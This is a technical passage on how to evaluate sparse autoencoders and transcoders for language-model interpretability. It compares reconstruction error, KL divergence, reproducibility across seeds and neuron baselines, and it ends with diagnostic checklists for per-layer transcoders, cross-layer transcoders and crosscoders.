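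Repeated runs show how large a difference has to be before chance is an unlikely explanation. Zhuo and colleagues found that pooling the layers lowered FVU by 0.57 points, but they ran each method only once. Suppose FVU varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2, or about 0.42 points, so a difference of 0.57 could easily be chance. If each method's FVU were averaged over four runs, the standard deviation of the difference would fall to 0.21 points, and the same 0.57 would be fairly convincing.

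### Why FVU is not enough

FVU can improve while the latents get worse. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tests TopK SAEs on artificial data with 22 well-represented features. With k = 4, the SAEs recovered all 22 in every run. With k = 13, the reconstruction error was about 34 times lower, but the SAEs recovered only 11% of the features. The extra active latents let an SAE rebuild the data from mixtures, so low error depended less on finding the true directions.

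A better encoder can improve reconstruction at a fixed L0 without learning better features. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over, did this in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial benchmark by exploiting the overlap between features.

On real language models, researchers have to use indirect tests. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space" in "outer space" and in "the space between his teeth". They checked whether the word's strongest latent differed between the two sentences when its meaning differed, and stayed the same otherwise. ReLU SAEs scored best, then JumpReLU, then TopK, although researchers developed JumpReLU and TopK to improve on ReLU's reconstruction.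 However, the test uses only the strongest latent, so a dictionary that represents the word itself with that latent and its meaning with a weaker one would score badly.

FVU also doesn't measure how errors affect the model's predictions, which researchers can measure with KL divergence. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), the error in the model's internal activations stayed low after one term was removed from the training loss, but KL divergence rose substantially when the trained layers replaced only some of the original ones.

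The result also depends on how many layers the test replaces, because replacing several MLPs at once gives later transcoders inputs with errors that may never have appeared in their training. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) compared transcoders with a method that splits a model's weights into simple parts. The weight-splitting method was more robust than end-to-end trained methods to differences between training and evaluation conditions. A comparison of objectives should therefore include tests that replace one layer and tests that replace all of them.

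Automated interpretability scores can be high even when the underlying model has learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues found this for some latents in SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise warns that an SAE can do well on reconstruction, interpretability and label prediction without capturing meaningful structure.

### Agreement across seeds

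If a latent reflects something in the model, it should usually reappear in another SAE trained from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs this way on the same MLP in Pythia 160M, with the same data in the same order. Only 42% of the latents had a close match in the other SAE. For an SAE with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Many of the unmatched latents were interpretable, so a single SAE probably misses many interpretable latents.

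The objective affects how often different runs learn matching latents. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contain a close match for its decoder direction, and unstable if at most 5% do.

| SAE on GPT-2, layer 7 | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
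| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

L1 gives the most reproducible latents but the worst reconstruction. Reproducibility doesn't make it the best objective, since a method can produce the same error in every run. The unstable latents also matter less than their number suggests. Removing even four times as many unstable latents as stable ones barely changed the reconstruction.

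Some instability between seeds may come from the data. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data in which 20 of 100 features lay in a single plane. SAEs from different seeds recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly but described the plane with different sets of directions. Comparing the subspaces spanned by groups of latents can therefore reveal agreement that comparing single latents would miss.

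### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

A transcoder should also beat the simplest alternative, using the MLP's own neurons as the units of explanation. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this with 13 openly released transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

These models have gated MLPs. The activation of neuron i is

$$h_i = \phi(g_i)\,u_i, \qquad g_i = w_i^{gate} \cdot x, \qquad u_i = w_i^{up} \cdot x,$$

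where φ is a smooth version of ReLU. When g<sub>i</sub> is large and positive, φ(g<sub>i</sub>) is close to g<sub>i</sub>, and the gradient of the activation with respect to the input is about

$$u_i\,w_i^{gate} + g_i\,w_i^{up}.$$

If g<sub>i</sub> and u<sub>i</sub> have similar sizes, this gradient points along w<sup>up</sup> + w<sup>gate</sup> when u<sub>i</sub> is positive and along w<sup>up</sup> − w<sup>gate</sup> when it is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore split each neuron into two units, one for each sign of its activation, and use these directions as their encoders. One unit's decoder is the neuron's output weight vector, and the other's is the negative of that vector.

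They call a latent a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both closely match those of the same neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 depending on the test. Neuron features fire more than ten times as often as other latents on average, so a small part of the dictionary can account for most of the activity. The figures below are for Gemma Scope 2 transcoders two-thirds of the way through each Gemma 3 model, with a threshold of 0.6:

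| Model size | Neuron features, share of latents | Neuron features, share of activations |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

The share depends on which layers are averaged and on the threshold. Averaged over the layers in the second half of each model, with a threshold of 0.7, it ranged from 14% to 59% and exceeded 50% in seven of the 13 transcoders.

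#### Which latents reappear

For the seed test, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B with k = 64. They counted a latent as shared if both its encoder and its decoder had a match above 0.7 in the other run.

| Latents in the dictionary | Shared latents | Shared latents that are neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 78% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 67% |
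| 256,000 | 20,400 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 48% |

A dictionary about 32 times as large had only about twice as many reproducible latents, partly because many TopK latents hardly moved during training. For latents that were not neuron features, the median cosine similarity between the trained encoder and its random starting direction was 0.48. Different seeds give different starting directions, so such latents are unlikely to match across seeds.

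The result for TopK doesn't hold for JumpReLU. At a width of about 262,000, a JumpReLU transcoder had 67,000 shared latents but only 13,000 neuron features, so at least four-fifths of its shared latents were not neuron features. A TopK transcoder from the same codebase had 28,000 shared latents.

Most of JumpReLU's large apparent advantage in reproducibility here may come from having fewer dead latents. About 202,000 of its latents fired in a sample of 200,000 tokens, compared with 83,000 for TopK. Of the latents that fired, about 33% were shared for JumpReLU and 34% for TopK. L0 also differed, at about 30 for JumpReLU and 64 for TopK.

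#### Do neuron features do most of the work?

Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP, the matrices of derivatives that describe how small changes in the input change the output. On layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the two matrices had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. Using only the neuron features gave almost the same similarity, while using only the other latents gave about 0.05.

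This supports their view that neuron features capture most of what the transcoder has learned about the MLP's computation. But the Jacobian covers only small changes, and one of their own interventions fits that view less well. They found 87 latents related to addition in a transcoder for Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the 63 that closely matched neurons lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 75.2%. Removing the other 24 had no noticeable effect, but removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider the 24 weaker matches artifacts of incomplete training, but the much larger drop when all 87 were removed suggests that these 24 can partly make up for the loss of the others.

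### Neurons as a baseline for transcoders

To compare whole replacement models, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the k strongest neuron activations in each layer. On Gemma 3 4B, this gave a high KL divergence and an FVU above 1. They then trained a linear correction,

$$\hat{y} = W_{recon}\,y_k + b,$$

where y<sub>k</sub> is the output of the pruned MLP. With this correction, the neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders but still a substantially higher FVU. The same pattern appeared in the other models. Adding a skip connection lowered the neurons' FVU further without improving KL divergence.

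Part of the structure that a transcoder reconstructs therefore seems to have little effect on predictions. But Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the correction partly to reduce KL divergence and used the transcoders without such a correction, which favours the neurons. Giving the transcoders the same correction would show how much of the neurons' lead comes from the extra training.

The two measures can also rank transcoders from the same codebase differently. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two TopK transcoders with k = 32, one with randomly initialized weights and one with encoders initialized along neuron directions. The randomly initialized transcoder had a lower FVU (0.195 vs. 0.209) but a higher KL divergence (1.29 vs. 1.16).

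#### Replacement scores

On attribution graphs for 30 prompts, Gemma Scope's JumpReLU transcoders had higher replacement scores than pruned neurons at an L0 of 10 to 100. TopK transcoders did not. It would be easy to conclude that JumpReLU produces better graphs, but the activation function is only one of several differences:

- Different developers trained them, with different code and at different scales.
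- Gemma Scope's transcoders predict the MLP's output after a further normalisation step.
- DeepMind used Matryoshka training.

The training code alone can change the results a lot. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained TopK transcoders with k = 64 and about 262,000 latents in two codebases. In their test sample, 259,000 latents fired with one codebase and only 83,000 with the other. They suspect that the scale of the starting encoder weights contributed. To credit JumpReLU with an improvement, researchers would have to train JumpReLU and TopK transcoders in the same codebase, with the same target and L0, and compare their replacement scores.

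#### What transcoders add

Transcoders have a clear advantage over neurons in detecting specific word pairs, such as "social security". Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 pairs in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. For each pair, they selected the Gemma Scope transcoder latent and the neuron that best separated texts containing the pair from texts containing only one of the two words. They then looked at the text that activated each one most strongly. That text contained the pair for 75.6% of the latents and none of the neurons.

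Much of this difference does not show up in prediction scores. With eight units from the first layer, predictions from neurons scored 0.991 and those from transcoder latents scored 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The neurons' activity was correlated with the pairs, but no single neuron clearly represented a pair. On a broader set of 113 classification tasks, neurons did at least as well as transcoders on all eight models tested.

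Matryoshka training may explain part of the transcoders' success with word pairs. On Qwen 3 4B, an ordinary TopK transcoder matched 2.6% of the pairs, while one with Matryoshka training matched 21.7%.

Transcoder latents are also easier to interpret than neurons across their full range of activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten text excerpts for each of two units and asked which unit a new excerpt belonged to. Neurons and transcoder latents scored about the same when the excerpts came only from the strongest activations, but neurons did noticeably worse when the excerpts came from the whole range. A neuron can therefore seem to have a single meaning if a researcher reads only its top examples.

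### A checklist for each architecture

For any dictionary, a good comparison includes FVU and KL divergence, measured on held-out text at several values of L0 with the activation function that will run at inference. It also includes the share of dead latents and the variation between seeds. A symptom in the tables below suggests where to look first, but it can have other causes. For instance, active latents in a CLT may concentrate in early layers because the CLT has correctly merged repeated concepts.

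#### Per-layer transcoder

| What to measure | Symptom | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| FVU and KL divergence at equal L0 | FVU falls but KL divergence does not | The loss rewards details that hardly affect predictions |
| Best activation sizes, with the active latents held fixed | Most activations should be larger | An L1 penalty causes shrinkage |
| Decoder overlap at several values of L0 | Overlap rises sharply as L0 falls | L0 is too low, so latents mix concepts |
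| Share of dead latents | Many latents die while L0 is falling | The penalty grows too quickly, or the loss for dead latents is too weak |
| Matches with neurons and with another seed | Few latents reappear except neuron features | Many latents have stayed close to their starting weights |

#### Cross-layer transcoder

| What to measure | Symptom | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| FVU and L0 in each layer | Middle layers have a high FVU but the same L0 as easy layers | A fixed budget per layer |
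| L0 in each layer, compared with per-layer transcoders | Active latents concentrate in early layers | Writing to extra layers adds too little to the penalty |
| Effect of blocking the interaction between two layers in the original model | The behaviour fails, though the CLT shows a single step | The loss allows a shortcut past a real intermediate step |
| L0 before and after the switch to fixed thresholds | L0 drops | The estimated thresholds are too high |
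| Replacement score at several values of L0 | One method leads only when it has more active latents | The comparison confuses sparsity with the quality of the latents |

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared latents in two public cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with their closest neurons. Latents with a larger share of their squared decoder norm in later layers matched less closely, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. They take this as preliminary evidence that the connections to later layers are unfaithful. But a latent that correctly merges neurons from several layers may not closely match any one of them.

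#### Two-model crosscoder

| What to measure | Symptom | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Latent scaling on each model's reconstruction error | A supposedly new latent also explains error in the base model | Complete shrinkage from an L1 penalty |
| Latent scaling on each model's reconstruction | The base model's reconstruction already contains the latent's contribution | Latent decoupling |
| Firing rates of shared and model-specific latents | Model-specific latents fire much more often | Too much competition for a limited number of latents |
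| Recovery of a known fine-tuned behaviour, checked by steering | No latent both matches the behaviour and changes it | The loss gives too little weight to small differences between the models |
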